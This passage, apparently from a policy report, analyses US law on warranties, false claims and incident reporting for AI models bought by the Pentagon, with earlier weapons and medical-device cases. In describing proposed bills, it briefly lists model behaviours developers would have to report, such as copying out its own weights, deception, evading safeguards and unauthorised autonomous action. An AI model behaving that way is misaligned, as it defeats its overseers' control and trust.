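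The code's warranties cover goods, meaning movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), the Third Circuit held that a computer program on a disk counts as goods, and courts have mostly treated ready-made software the same way. Courts have been more willing to treat custom programming or access to a hosted program as a service. A service provider usually promises only reasonable care, unless the contract says more.

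A developer that hosts its own model and sends back answers looks like a service provider. The models on the Pentagon's classified systems are harder to categorize. The developer delivers a copy that it cannot then alter, as with packaged software, but the copy runs on a cloud company's computers. According to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, some federal agencies buy AI software as a product and others pay a vendor to supply AI capabilities and outputs continuously.

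State sales law does not bind the federal government in its own contracts, although judges often consult it. It can apply to the earlier sale, from a developer to the integrator that supplies the government. *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, by the procurement lawyers Koesters and Lemons, says that companies increasingly obtain foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) under licences that disclaim warranties. An integrator might therefore promise the Pentagon that a targeting tool is fit for its purpose without a matching promise from the developer of the model that ranks the targets. The integrator then has good reason to run its own tests on the model or to promise less.

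### The federal clause for commercial products

Federal contracts for commercial items, such as the Pentagon's Maven licences, include standard clause 52.212-4. Under paragraph (o) of its long-standing text, the contractor warrants that what it delivers is merchantable and fit for "the particular purpose described in this contract".

Under *12.404 Warranties* (2026) in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, the government can rely on the fitness warranty when the seller knows the particular purpose and the government relied on the seller's skill and judgment. This is somewhat narrower than the commercial code, under which the seller need only have had reason to know the purpose. Merchantability requires only that items be of "average, fair or medium-grade quality" and comparable with others in the trade.

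The remedies are modest. Under the next paragraph of the clause, (p), the contractor is not liable for consequential damages from defects in items the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Consequential damages are losses a defect causes beyond the reduced value of the product. The government can require the contractor to repair or replace a faulty product or perform a service again, as in the Environmental Protection Agency's version of the clause, *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Items (FAR Deviation)* (2021). If a model's mistake sends a missile into the wrong building, the Pentagon might get a better model or a lower price, but it could not normally recover the cost of the missile or of compensating the victims' families.

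The standard federal contract clause for simple goods, which appears in CustomsMobile's *Warranty of Supplies of a Noncomplex Nature* (2003), gives the government a written warranty but excludes the implied warranties of merchantability and fitness.

### What the 2025 rewrite changed

In 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting the FAR to make it shorter. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* has required Pentagon contracting officers to use the new rules for commercial products, instead of the codified text, since 1 February 2026. The new version, *FAR Overhaul*, still requires the standard clause. Agencies may tailor the clause, including its warranty paragraph, to fit commercial custom, but they may not change certain paragraphs that implement statutes. Agencies could tailor the old clause too.

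The guidance on warranties is now a single sentence, which tells officers to take advantage of commercial warranties and use them for repair and replacement. It no longer explains the implied warranties of fitness and merchantability. It also no longer requires officers, when a seller's terms exclude those warranties, to make sure that the seller will at least repair or replace defective items found within a reasonable time.

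The deletion of a passage about intended use may matter more. Under the old rules on commercial products, an agency's statement of need for larger purchases would generally explain how the agency intended to use the product, "in terms of function to be performed" or the performance it required. Schwabe's side-by-side comparison, *Part 12—Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), shows the old passage. The new Part 12 has no equivalent and calls only for a description of the requirements for the items. An officer can still write down the intended use, and other parts of the rules may encourage it. But a seller cannot warrant fitness for a purpose that nobody has described, and the new Part 12 does less to prompt officers to describe one.

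The rules on software also favour the seller. Agencies must buy commercial software under the licences that companies customarily offer the public, as long as those licences are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. *FAR Overhaul* adds that agencies generally must not require vendors to hand over technical information that they do not customarily give the public. A developer could argue that this covers its error rate on drone footage. The Pentagon could reply that test results are different from source code, or that it needs the error rate to decide whether the software meets its requirements.

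An officer can also lose the warranty by attaching the vendor's licence to the contract. The standard clause has long included a ranking for settling conflicts between documents, which puts software licences above the warranty paragraph. If the licence disclaims fitness and the officer does not strike out the disclaimer, it probably overrides the warranty. The wording of all these rules could change again. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the council that writes the FAR proposed permanent versions of twenty parts in June, and some of the proposals go beyond the temporary rules.

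### Agreements and licences with no warranty

An "other transaction" agreement falls outside the FAR, so it contains the standard warranty only if the two sides include it. A determined buyer could negotiate a much stronger promise, such as a maximum error rate on a named task and a refund if the model exceeds it, but one who hurries and accepts the developer's usual terms could get no promise of fitness at all. If the agreement doesn't mention fitness, a court might draw on the commercial code, but an "as is" clause would leave it little basis for finding a warranty.

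OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard licence for free software. The licence supplies the work "as is", expressly disclaims fitness for a particular purpose and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate. These terms are reasonable for something a company gives away to strangers, but they also apply to a military unit that downloads the models, which therefore gets no warranty that they are fit for its purpose.

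Outsiders can seldom see what the Pentagon has agreed to. Trope notes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that even Google's contract for the original Project Maven, which prompted thousands of its employees to protest, is not public. So it is hard to tell whether the Pentagon has been accepting developers' disclaimers or striking them out.

### The weapons warranty law

Congress once tried to make weapons warranties compulsory. In the 1970s and 1980s, it repeatedly heard about weapons that broke down, failed at their missions or arrived with defects. According to *Weapon Systems Warranties*, Senator Mark Andrews believed the best way to stop "slipshod quality" was to make manufacturers responsible through warranties. The Pentagon strongly opposed a blanket requirement, but Congress passed a first version anyway. After complaints that it was unworkable, Congress replaced it with an amended version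 in the defense authorization act for 1985.

The law, 10 U.S.C. 2403, applied to production contracts for weapons that cost more than $100,000 each or more than $10 million in total. The main contractor had to guarantee that the weapon matched the design and manufacturing requirements in the contract, that it had no defects in materials or workmanship on delivery, and that it met the contract's "essential performance requirements". The Secretary of Defense decided which capabilities were essential and could waive the guarantee if it was not worth its cost or not in the interest of national defense.

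GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1996) examined how warranties worked across 38 contracts. Only eight, covering four weapon systems, had records of both what the warranty cost and what the government claimed. The government paid $94 million for those eight warranties and received $5 million in repairs and compensation, or about $1 for every $19 spent. GAO applied the average price of a warranty to all relevant contracts and estimated that the armed services were spending about $271 million a year on warranties.

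Warranties on 72 F-15E fighters cost $12 million, far too much for the faults that people found. The program office found 260 possible claims, and the manufacturer accepted 134 of them, at an average repair cost of about $3,000, for a total of $402,000. It rejected the others for various reasons, including that nobody had kept the broken part for it to inspect. Even if it had accepted all 260, the government would have recovered only $780,000, less than 7 percent of the warranties' price.

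People also failed to report faults. At the Army's tank command, units filed 537 claims out of a possible 8,567 on 21 contracts. The Air Force estimated that maintenance crews reported only 15 to 20 percent of failures on the required forms. Crews had to get aircraft flying again, and they sometimes did this by taking a good part from another aircraft, which could void the warranty.

Some warranties guaranteed only performance that the product already exceeded. In the 1994 purchase of F-16 fighters, the contractor warranted that the aircraft would be reliable on 90 percent of missions and available 85 percent of the time. The F-16 had been in production for years, and in the official measurement period it achieved 97.2 percent reliability and 91 percent availability. The program office had requested a waiver of the warranty requirement but was refused after eight months. Across the Pentagon,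 only 21 waiver requests had reached the required level since 1985, because officials found it easier to buy a useless warranty than to get a waiver.

GAO thought warranties were inherently a poor fit for weapons. A warranty is partly insurance, which spreads a risk over many customers, but a fighter aircraft usually has one buyer, who ends up paying for the whole risk. Companies that sell to the public also use warranties to signal quality to customers who know little about the product, whereas the Pentagon had often helped design the weapon and had tested it. A contractor facing ruinous claims could expect the government to rescue it, as the Pentagon had done for struggling contractors at a cost of $4.3 billion between 1959 and 1993.

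The evidence about cost is fairly strong, although it rests on a few contracts. An Army study of 36 expired missile warranties found a better but still poor return, with $12.5 million in repairs from warranties that cost $27.9 million. The evidence about quality is weaker, because nobody had compared similar weapons with and without a warranty. A warranty that made a manufacturer more careful would have led to fewer claims and looked like even worse value. To rule this out, GAO relied mainly on interviews, in which most program officials said that warranties had improved quality little or not at all.

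The Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the warranty law in 1992, and an advisory panel on acquisition law agreed in 1993. Congress at first only eased the reporting requirements. It repealed the law in 1997, after GAO's review, and left program managers to decide when a warranty was worth buying. The general rule in the Federal Acquisition Regulation is that a warranty's benefits must be "commensurate with the cost".

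### Whether AI warranties would do better

Some of GAO's objections are less persuasive for AI. The Pentagon did not help design the frontier models it buys and cannot learn much by inspecting them, so it is closer to an ordinary customer, who can learn about a product from its warranty. It can also switch between several developers, which makes it harder for any of them to overcharge. And a developer with millions of customers can spread the risk of ordinary faults among them, but not the risk of faults that appear only in targeting, because very few of its customers choose targets.

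A warranty claim for an AI system might be easier to document than one for hardware. Nobody has to keep a broken part, because a log can preserve the request, the data and the model's answer, and a tester can run the same request again. But the failure might be harder to notice. A mechanic knows when a fuel pump has failed, while an operator may never learn that the model misidentified a school bus. GAO found that units often did not report even the failures they could see.

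The F-16's empty guarantee is the easiest mistake to repeat in an AI contract, because a developer would readily warrant a score that its model has already achieved on a public test. A warranty would benefit the Pentagon only if it covered performance on the Pentagon's own task and data, at a level the developer could plausibly miss.

### One model under two contracts

Suppose the Pentagon buys a model as a commercial product, with the standard warranty, under a contract that describes its purpose as "target nomination in urban terrain". Operators use it to pick out enemy vehicles in drone video of a city, and 30 of every 100 nominations are wrong. The Pentagon has a reasonable claim because the developer knew the purpose from the contract.

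The claim could still fail if the Pentagon's own testers approved the model before the purchase, because the developer could say that the government relied on them and not on the developer's judgment. The developer could also argue that a tool is fit for its purpose even if 30 percent of its suggestions are wrong, as long as a person reviews them. The contract gives no figure that would settle the argument. In discussing the government contractor defense, Koesters and Lemons point out that AI systems meet their specifications only with some probability. The same problem applies to a promise of fitness.

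Suppose instead that the contract allows "any lawful use" and specifies no other purpose. The law permits the Pentagon to use a model to write press releases, translate intercepted messages and nominate targets. Read literally, the warranty would be a promise that the model is good at all of these, but a court is unlikely to believe that either side meant this. It would more probably find that the contract describes no particular purpose and leave the Pentagon with the warranty of merchantability. The developer would meet that warranty if competing models also get 30 nominations in 100 wrong, because its model would be of average quality.

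The Pentagon might have emails or briefing slides showing that the developer knew about the targeting work. That could be enough to establish a warranty of fitness for that work under the commercial code, but it is doubtful under the federal clause, because the warranty there refers to the purpose described in the contract.

This gap is easy to close, because an any-lawful-use clause covers what the buyer may do, while a warranty covers how well the product works. A contract can allow every lawful use and list a few for which the developer promises fitness. The Pentagon could then use the model for any other lawful purpose at its own risk.

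### Stating the limits

A better contract would add what the developer knows. Suppose the developer tested the model on drone video from twelve cities and found that 6 percent of its nominations were wrong by day and 22 percent at night, but ran no tests in snow or on infrared images. The contract would include all this. The developer would then promise an error rate of no more than 10 percent by day in similar cities, and give no warranty for night, snow or infrared.

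Separate figures for day and night footage make each side responsible for what it controls. With a single promise of 10 percent overall, the same model could keep or break the promise depending on when the Pentagon chose to fly. If a share *n* of the nominations come from night footage, the overall error rate is 6 + 16*n* percent, which exceeds 10 percent when *n* is more than a quarter.

The buyer learns from this contract that it should not rely on the model at night without more checks. It also has a claim if the daytime figure proves false, and perhaps a much more serious one under the False Claims Act if the developer knew the figure was false. The contract also protects the developer, because the Pentagon could hardly claim to have relied on the developer's judgment about night flights after reading that 22 percent of night nominations were wrong. The same passage would help the developer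 meet the warning condition of the government contractor defense.

Developers may still resist disclosing a specific error rate because it can become an express warranty. Claiming that the model is "our most reliable yet" commits them to nothing, so a cautious lawyer may prefer it. A developer can reduce the risk by presenting the error rate as the result of a test it describes. It then vouches for the test's method and result, and promises a level of performance in the field only if it chooses to.

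## Laws that require sellers to report failures and forbid false claims

Even a seller that gives no warranty may not lie about its product. US law heavily punishes contractors that mislead the government about what it is buying, but seldom requires them to disclose problems unasked. A developer that knowingly states a false error rate may have to pay three times what the falsehood cost the government, but leaving the error rate out is usually legal.

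### What makes a claim false

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers that cheated the Union Army. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false or fraudulent claim for federal money, causes someone else to submit one, or makes a false statement material to one. Any request for payment can be a claim, so the act covers other transaction agreements as well as standard contracts. A developer that never bills the government can also be liable if its false figures lead an integrator to charge the Pentagon for a tool that does not perform as described.

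A seller can be liable under the False Claims Act for fraud in winning a contract, even if the invoice itself contains no false statement. In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), electrical contractors around Pittsburgh had rigged their bids for public works, and the Supreme Court held that the fraud tainted the payments that followed. A false target-recognition rate in a sales briefing could also taint later payments if it helped the developer win the contract.

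Suppose a developer tells the Pentagon that its model correctly identified 94 percent of vehicles in a test. The statement is false if no test produced that result. It may also be false if the developer ran five tests and presented the best result as typical. A small gap between the stated rate and later performance is weak evidence that the statement was false, because conditions change and samples vary. A model that is right 94 percent of the time could easily get 91 of the next hundred images right.

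### What the seller has to know

Under the act, people act knowingly if they know that information is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. Nobody has to prove intent to defraud the government.

The Supreme Court explained this standard in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Pharmacies had to tell government health programmes their "usual and customary" prices for drugs. The defendant companies reported their higher retail prices, although many customers paid less under discount schemes. They argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it their way. The Court unanimously held that the standard depends on what the companies themselves believed when they submitted the claims.

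The phrase "hallucination rate" is at least as ambiguous. One developer may count only invented citations, while another counts every statement that the source material does not support. Suppose a company gets 2 percent by the narrow count and 11 percent by the broad one, and its staff write to each other that the Pentagon will assume the broad one. If the company quotes 2 percent without stating the definition, it cannot excuse itself later by showing that the narrow definition was reasonable.

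This standard is stricter than the warning condition of the government contractor defense, which requires actual knowledge. A developer that quotes an accuracy figure for infrared images without having tested any is probably reckless. One that avoids reading new test results so it can keep quoting an older, better figure may be deliberately ignorant. But a developer that has never tested infrared images and makes no claim about them has said nothing false.

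### Half-truths and materiality

A true statement can mislead by what it leaves out. *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) began with the death of Yarushka Rivera, a teenage patient at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Her parents learned that most of the staff who treated her lacked the required licences. The clinic had billed the government using codes for specific services, such as individual therapy. The Supreme Court held that such bills can be misleading half-truths, because anyone reading the codes would assume qualified people had provided the treatment.

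The Court compared the clinic to a job applicant whose CV lists past jobs and then retirement, but omits that the "retirement" was a prison sentence for bank fraud. A developer might similarly report that its model was right in 94 percent of daytime tests but omit that it was right in 60 percent of night tests. If the contract requires 90 percent at all hours, an invoice for an "all-hours recognition tool" looks much like the clinic's bills. If the contract doesn't mention night, the government's case is harder, because *Escobar* concerned silence about requirements that the seller had broken. The government would have to argue that the daytime figure misled it into signing.

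The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it would tend to influence the decision to pay. The Court called this test demanding and rejected the idea that a health contractor could commit fraud by failing to mention that it used foreign staplers when its contract called for American ones. But the government need not label a requirement as a condition of payment for it to be material. A supplier that knows the government routinely cancels contracts for guns that do not shoot knows that this defect is material, even if the contract never says the guns must shoot. In a targeting contract, the rate at which a model mistakes civilian buildings for military ones would surely be material, but its score on a school mathematics test probably would not be.

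### Triple damages and insiders

A company that violates the act owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $29,000 (in 2025) for each false claim. Suppose the Pentagon pays $40 million for a model in 20 instalments, but would have paid only $30 million had it known the true error rate. The government has lost $10 million, so the company owes $30 million, plus less than $600,000 in penalties. If the model was worthless for its purpose, the government could argue that it lost the whole $40 million.

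Under the False Claims Act, a company that reports its own violation within 30 days of learning about it and before any proceedings begin, and that cooperates fully, may have to pay only double the government's damages instead of triple. Larger federal contracts have long included a clause requiring contractors to disclose credible evidence that they have violated the act. The clause requires a developer to correct a false error rate, but not to volunteer an error rate that nobody has asked for.

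Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf. They receive 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. In the example, an engineer who exposed the false error rate might collect between $4.5 million and $7.7 million if the department took over. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that these suits are unconstitutional because they give private citizens powers that belong to government officers, and the case went to appeal.

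Insiders may be well placed to sue over false claims about AI. Koesters and Lemons list claims about accuracy, hallucination rates, bias mitigation and human control among those that could lead to such suits. They argue that because outsiders find performance claims hard to verify, former employees can more easily create a factual dispute about what the government was promised and what it received. An employee who has seen the internal evaluations can identify results the company left out. Proving how the model performed in a classified targeting cell would be much harder, because few of the developer's employees see it used there.

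The threat of such suits makes published figures more trustworthy, but it also gives developers a reason to publish none, as does the risk of creating an express warranty. The Pentagon can prevent this by making a measured error rate a condition of the sale. The developer then has to state a rate and faces penalties under the act if it states a false one.

### When the buyer knew

The act helps a buyer much less if the buyer pays for a system it knows is faulty. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court wrote that if the government pays in full despite actually knowing that a requirement was violated, this is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

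Trinity Industries changed the dimensions of a steel unit that caps the end of a highway guardrail without telling the Federal Highway Administration. A competitor sued on the government's behalf, a jury found fraud, and the judgment came to $663 million. The Fifth Circuit overturned the judgment in 2017 because the agency had heard the allegations before the trial, confirmed that the product qualified for federal money and continued to support its purchase.

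Suppose Pentagon testers find that a model's error rate is 20 percent, not the advertised 5 percent, and the Pentagon renews the licence because it is fighting a war and has nothing better. The developer could cite the renewal as evidence that the error rate did not matter. The government could reply that it had no real choice, or that the officials who approved payment never saw the testers' report. Courts also distinguish between hearing an allegation and knowing that it is true.

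For the same reason, disclosing a poor error rate legally protects an honest developer. If the developer gives the contracting officer the 20 percent figure and the Pentagon buys anyway, a later fraud suit over that figure would almost certainly fail.

### The Pentagon's 72-hour safety clause

Clause 252.246-7003 of the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules already requires some suppliers to report potential safety issues. Under its long-standing text, a contractor must notify contracting officers within 72 hours of discovering certain faults or receiving credible information about them, and must provide a written account within five working days. The Pentagon has been rewriting the supplement, so newer contracts may word the duty differently.

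The clause covers any nonconformance (failure to meet the contract's requirements) in a part that the Pentagon has designated as a critical safety item. It also covers a nonconformance or deficiency in a wider system, or in a part integral to one, if the problem may have a "safety impact", meaning a death, a serious injury, the loss of a weapon system or property damage above $1 million. Notifying the Pentagon is not an admission of responsibility, which removes one reason for sellers not to report.

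This clause could cover an AI model, but only in some contracts. A vision model that guides a drone is plausibly an integral part of a weapon system. The clause is less likely to appear in a general licence to run a chatbot on a classified network or in an other transaction agreement. When an integrator's contract includes the clause, the integrator must pass the duty down to suppliers of integral subsystems, who could include the model's developer.

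Suppose the clause applies, and six months after delivery the developer finds that its drone model mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in infrared images. If the contract allows 10 percent of labels to be wrong and the model still meets that limit, the fault may not be a nonconformance. It could still be a deficiency that may cause a death, so the developer would be wise to report it. The definition doesn't say whose death counts, though it was probably written with troops and maintenance crews in mind more than people on the ground.

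The clause works less well for an error rate that both sides knew when they signed, because the 72 hours start when the supplier discovers a problem. It also does not specify how hard a supplier must look for problems. A developer that cannot see how the military uses its model may never receive the credible information that would start the 72 hours.

### Documents for federal buyers

Civilian agencies have begun to ask language-model vendors for standard documents. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain at least four things when they buy a large language model: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources that help people use the product; and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies can also ask for more detail about training and evaluations.

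The memorandum's purpose is to carry out a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", which requires federal agencies to buy models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The documents it requires could tell a buyer a good deal about a model's limits, but they need not include an error rate for the agency's own task. A vendor could probably meet the minimum requirements with a system card it had already published.

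Military targeting mostly falls outside these rules. Two earlier budget office memoranda, from April 2025, set out how agencies should buy and use AI, including testing for high-impact uses, but they exclude AI in national security systems. Under federal law, these include systems used for intelligence, for commanding military forces or as an integral part of a weapon. The executive order behind the December memorandum also directed the budget office to make exceptions for national security systems as appropriate. The Pentagon may therefore have to collect more documents when it buys a chatbot to answer questions about pensions than when it buys a model to rank targets.

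Congress has started to fill part of the gap. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses and guidelines for buying future ones. These duties fall on the Pentagon, which can meet them only if it runs its own tests or persuades developers to share theirs.

### S. 4656: incident reports from frontier developers

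Several bills introduced in 2026 would make AI developers report problems directly, but none appears to have become law by early December. The most detailed is S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 2 June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee.

The bill would require a reporting clause in every Pentagon agreement to develop, host, integrate or provide AI. New contracts would include it from 30 days after enactment, and the Pentagon would have to add it to existing ones within 90 days. The duty would apply to companies that develop or provide a frontier model, which the bill defines as a general-purpose or other large-scale model that the Secretary of Defense has designated as important to national security. It might not cover a small, purpose-built detector, even one that a targeting system uses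 to identify tanks.

Developers would have 72 hours to report four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by the model itself to copy them out
- attempts by foreign adversaries to obtain sensitive information or systems
- a compromise of the software, hardware, data or other supplies behind the model
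- tampering with training data, safety filters, monitoring or similar components

Developers would have seven days to report two other kinds of incident: serious vulnerabilities, such as backdoors, and "materially concerning model behavior" that they had not previously disclosed to the Pentagon. The bill's examples of such behavior include deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action and new abilities in cyberattack or biological weapons. The seven days would start when the developer discovers something listed in the Pentagon's guidance, or something that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. The secretary could add further incidents but would have to set a separate deadline for them.

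Most of these categories concern spies, thieves and saboteurs. The examples of worrying behaviour mainly describe models that are too capable or disobedient, but a model used in a targeting cell may simply make mistakes. Those mistakes could count under a final catch-all for behaviour that poses a significant risk to the Pentagon's operations or personnel. It would probably cover a newly discovered tendency to label American trucks as enemy vehicles. A tendency to label schools as barracks is less certain to be covered, because a developer would have to argue that killing foreign civilians endangers American operations. Such killings usually do, but the Pentagon could settle the matter by listing target misidentification as an example in its guidance.

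The words "not previously disclosed" give developers a useful incentive to describe a model's weaknesses before the sale, since they will then have fewer sudden reports to make afterwards. But a developer might also be tempted to hand over a very long list in the hope that it covers any later problem.

Each report would have to describe, as far as the company knew, the incident, the model affected, the possible effect on missions and the company's response. The secretary would send it to the contracting officer, the Pentagon's AI office, Cyber Command and several other offices, and notify Congress within seven days. The list of recipients does not include the units using the model, though the secretary could add them.

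For high-consequence uses, the bill would place the wider duty to disclose on the Pentagon. Before AI could support lethal targeting, officials would have to complete realistic tests and document "known limitations, failure modes, and assumptions". A senior official would have to approve the use in writing, and Congress would normally receive a summary of the tests and limitations 15 days before the first deployment. The people accountable for decisions would need training on how the system fails. The bill does not require the developer to supply material for any of these steps.

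It would also bar the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or, with some exceptions, to build profiles of people in the United States. The Pentagon could field autonomous weapons only in limited roles, such as intercepting missiles or defending a base against incoming drones with an operator supervising, and only after testing and legal review. These limits would legally bind the government whatever its contracts said.

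### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed the narrower Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the bill would cover companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet some other conditions. If the contract ceiling counts, that seems to include the four frontier developers that received contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. A developer whose model reaches the Pentagon only through an integrator might have no such deal and so might not be covered.

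The companies would have to share their security practices, say who has access to model weights and training, and report suspected incidents. They would also have to describe past cases in which models evaded safeguards, acted without being prompted or behaved in other concerning ways. The deadlines are similar to those in S. 4656: 72 hours for national security incidents such as stolen weights, and seven days for serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour.

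Each company would have to certify at least every 90 days that its submissions were still accurate and complete. This could make the False Claims Act much more relevant, because a company that knew its earlier account had become misleading could no longer stay silent. The government would still have to show that the false certificate was material and connected to a payment.

The bill's sponsors mostly cite security concerns. Banks told DefenseScoop that adversaries were working to steal American technology and that the Pentagon needed to stop insider threats. Gillibrand spoke more broadly of powerful AI deployed without commonsense guardrails. Vincent also describes the bill as covering algorithmic failures, but the items reported from its text do not include error rates on military tasks.

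### AI incidents in the 2027 defense bill

The House proposal comes closest to covering ordinary mistakes. The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a Pentagon-wide program to collect, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include events in which an AI system "materially degrades mission performance or reliability" in real use or realistic tests. They would also include unintended harm and near misses that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

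A vulnerability could be a "systemic issue" that might affect a mission or create a safety risk. So a developer or tester who found that a model often confused mosques with warehouses could report the pattern before anyone acted on a wrong label. The incident definition is harder to apply to a model that has always performed badly, because such a model degrades a mission only compared with whatever the military would have used instead.

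The secretary would have to require "prompt" reporting, but the draft sets no deadline and does not state that contractors must report. Contractors and subcontractors could use a protected channel, and the Pentagon could not take adverse action against them solely because of a good-faith report. This addresses a developer's fear of losing the contract by reporting honestly, though the Pentagon could still drop a developer after confirming that its model was poor.

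A designated official would decide whether each problem needed a local, program-level or Pentagon-wide response. For the most widespread problems, the Pentagon would need a written plan and would have to check that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. Congress would receive annual reports from 2027 to 2031. But the same draft also aims to get new models onto Pentagon platforms within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to discover how they fail.

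By July, the incident program had become section 1502 of the House bill, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee put a central repository for incident reports into its own bill, as part of a plan to write the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons and AI into law. Representative Ronny Jackson's weaker proposal, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), calls for security guidance that AI contractors would not have to follow.

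The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before over the war in Iran. The House had also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill to its version. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' texts in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the Senate's had still passed only a committee. Congress usually finishes the annual defense bill in December, and negotiators often rewrite or drop provisions that appear in only one chamber's version.

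### Civil laws that demand accuracy figures

European law requires sellers of high-risk AI to disclose information that the American proposals mostly leave out. Under Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, the instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The provider must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, policing, border control and medicine.

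A European border agency could therefore learn from the instructions how often a covered system misidentifies people and whether poor lighting causes more errors. An army buying a similar system to identify enemy fighters would have no right to those instructions, because the act excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A product that the seller also offers for civil use can still fall under the act. An army could ask for the civil instructions, but they would cover only the civil task.

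These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems for civil buyers from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most systems, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

American medical rules are an example of a more mature system. Labels for laboratory tests must include, where appropriate, figures such as sensitivity (the share of people with a disease whom the test detects) and specificity (the share without it whom the test clears). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often sets similar conditions for diagnostic software. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, the software detected 87.4 percent of patients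 whose disease was more than mild and cleared 89.5 percent of the others. The FDA also listed patients who should not use it, including those with persistent vision loss or previous laser treatment of the eye.

A comparable label for a targeting aid would give the rate of missed military targets separately from the rate of civilian objects wrongly marked as targets, and list the settings in which operators should not use it. Regulators can require such a label for IDx-DR partly because the software performs only one task. For a general-purpose model, the Pentagon would have to choose which tasks need a label.

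Medical device law also requires a hospital to tell both the manufacturer and the FDA within ten working days of learning that a device may have contributed to a patient's death. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to report to the FDA deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The House's AI incident program would gather reports from military users but would not require the Pentagon to pass them on to the model's developer.

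## Case histories of sellers who knew more than they said

The False Claims Act and the duty to warn have an effect only if someone outside the company learns what the seller knew. That took about 14 years for a type of earplug that the US military bought for more than a decade. Body armor, a British patrol aircraft, hospital software and school weapons scanners have similar histories. The Army did warn users of an air defense system in Saudi Arabia about a fault in 1991, but the warning was too vague to help them.

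### Earplugs too short for some ears

The Combat Arms Earplug had an olive end that blocked steady noise and a yellow end that blocked gunfire but let speech through. Aearo Technologies, which 3M bought in 2007, sold it to the US military from July 1999.

According to *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation* (US District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2020), the Army became interested after trials, some on French soldiers, of a one-ended plug with the same kind of filter. It preferred a two-ended version, which was easier to hand out. The Army's hearing specialist found Aearo's first samples too long for the standard carrying case and for use under a fastened helmet, so Aearo shortened the stem. In November 1999, four months after the first sale, the company realised it had never measured how much noise the finished earplug blocked.

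In July 2000, after poor test results, two Aearo employees wrote in an internal report that the plug was too short to insert properly, especially for people with medium or large ear canals. The flanges on the outer end could also spring back and loosen the plug, often without the wearer noticing. The testers got acceptable results by folding those flanges back first, but Aearo had not designed the plug to be worn that way.

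Aearo never gave the Army this report, though the two sides disputed what else it had told the government about its tests. Soldiers were unlikely to discover the fault because they often could not feel the plug loosen. The harm is also hard to measure. Fortune's *3M agrees to pay over $5 billion in military earplugs case settlement* (2023) cites government records of 971,990 tinnitus claims by veterans in 2012, but gunfire and engines can damage soldiers' hearing even when their earplugs fit.

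The report came out through a lawsuit that a rival, Moldex-Metric, brought against 3M in 2014. 3M stopped selling the earplug in 2015, and Moldex filed a whistleblower suit under the False Claims Act in 2016. In July 2018 3M agreed to pay $9.1 million, with no finding of liability. Moldex received $1.9 million of it, according to the US Department of Justice's *3M Company Agrees to Pay $9.1 Million to Resolve Allegations*.

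Service members then sued over their injuries, and 3M invoked the government contractor defense. Judge Casey Rodgers rejected that defense in July 2020 because the Army had neither hired Aearo to design the plug nor approved precise specifications for it. Aearo had nearly 30 pages of drawings and descriptions but showed the Army none of them. The Army had asked only for a plug that fitted its case and helmet, which left the design to the company.

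Rodgers therefore did not have to decide whether Aearo had met the defense's warning condition. Disclosure might still have helped 3M, because a reorder by a buyer who knows about a product's defects can count towards approval of the design, but Rodgers found no evidence of such a reorder. 3M also argued that the Army had told it to leave instructions out of bulk shipments because military audiologists would train each soldier. Rodgers replied that the company could have printed warnings on the outside of the boxes.

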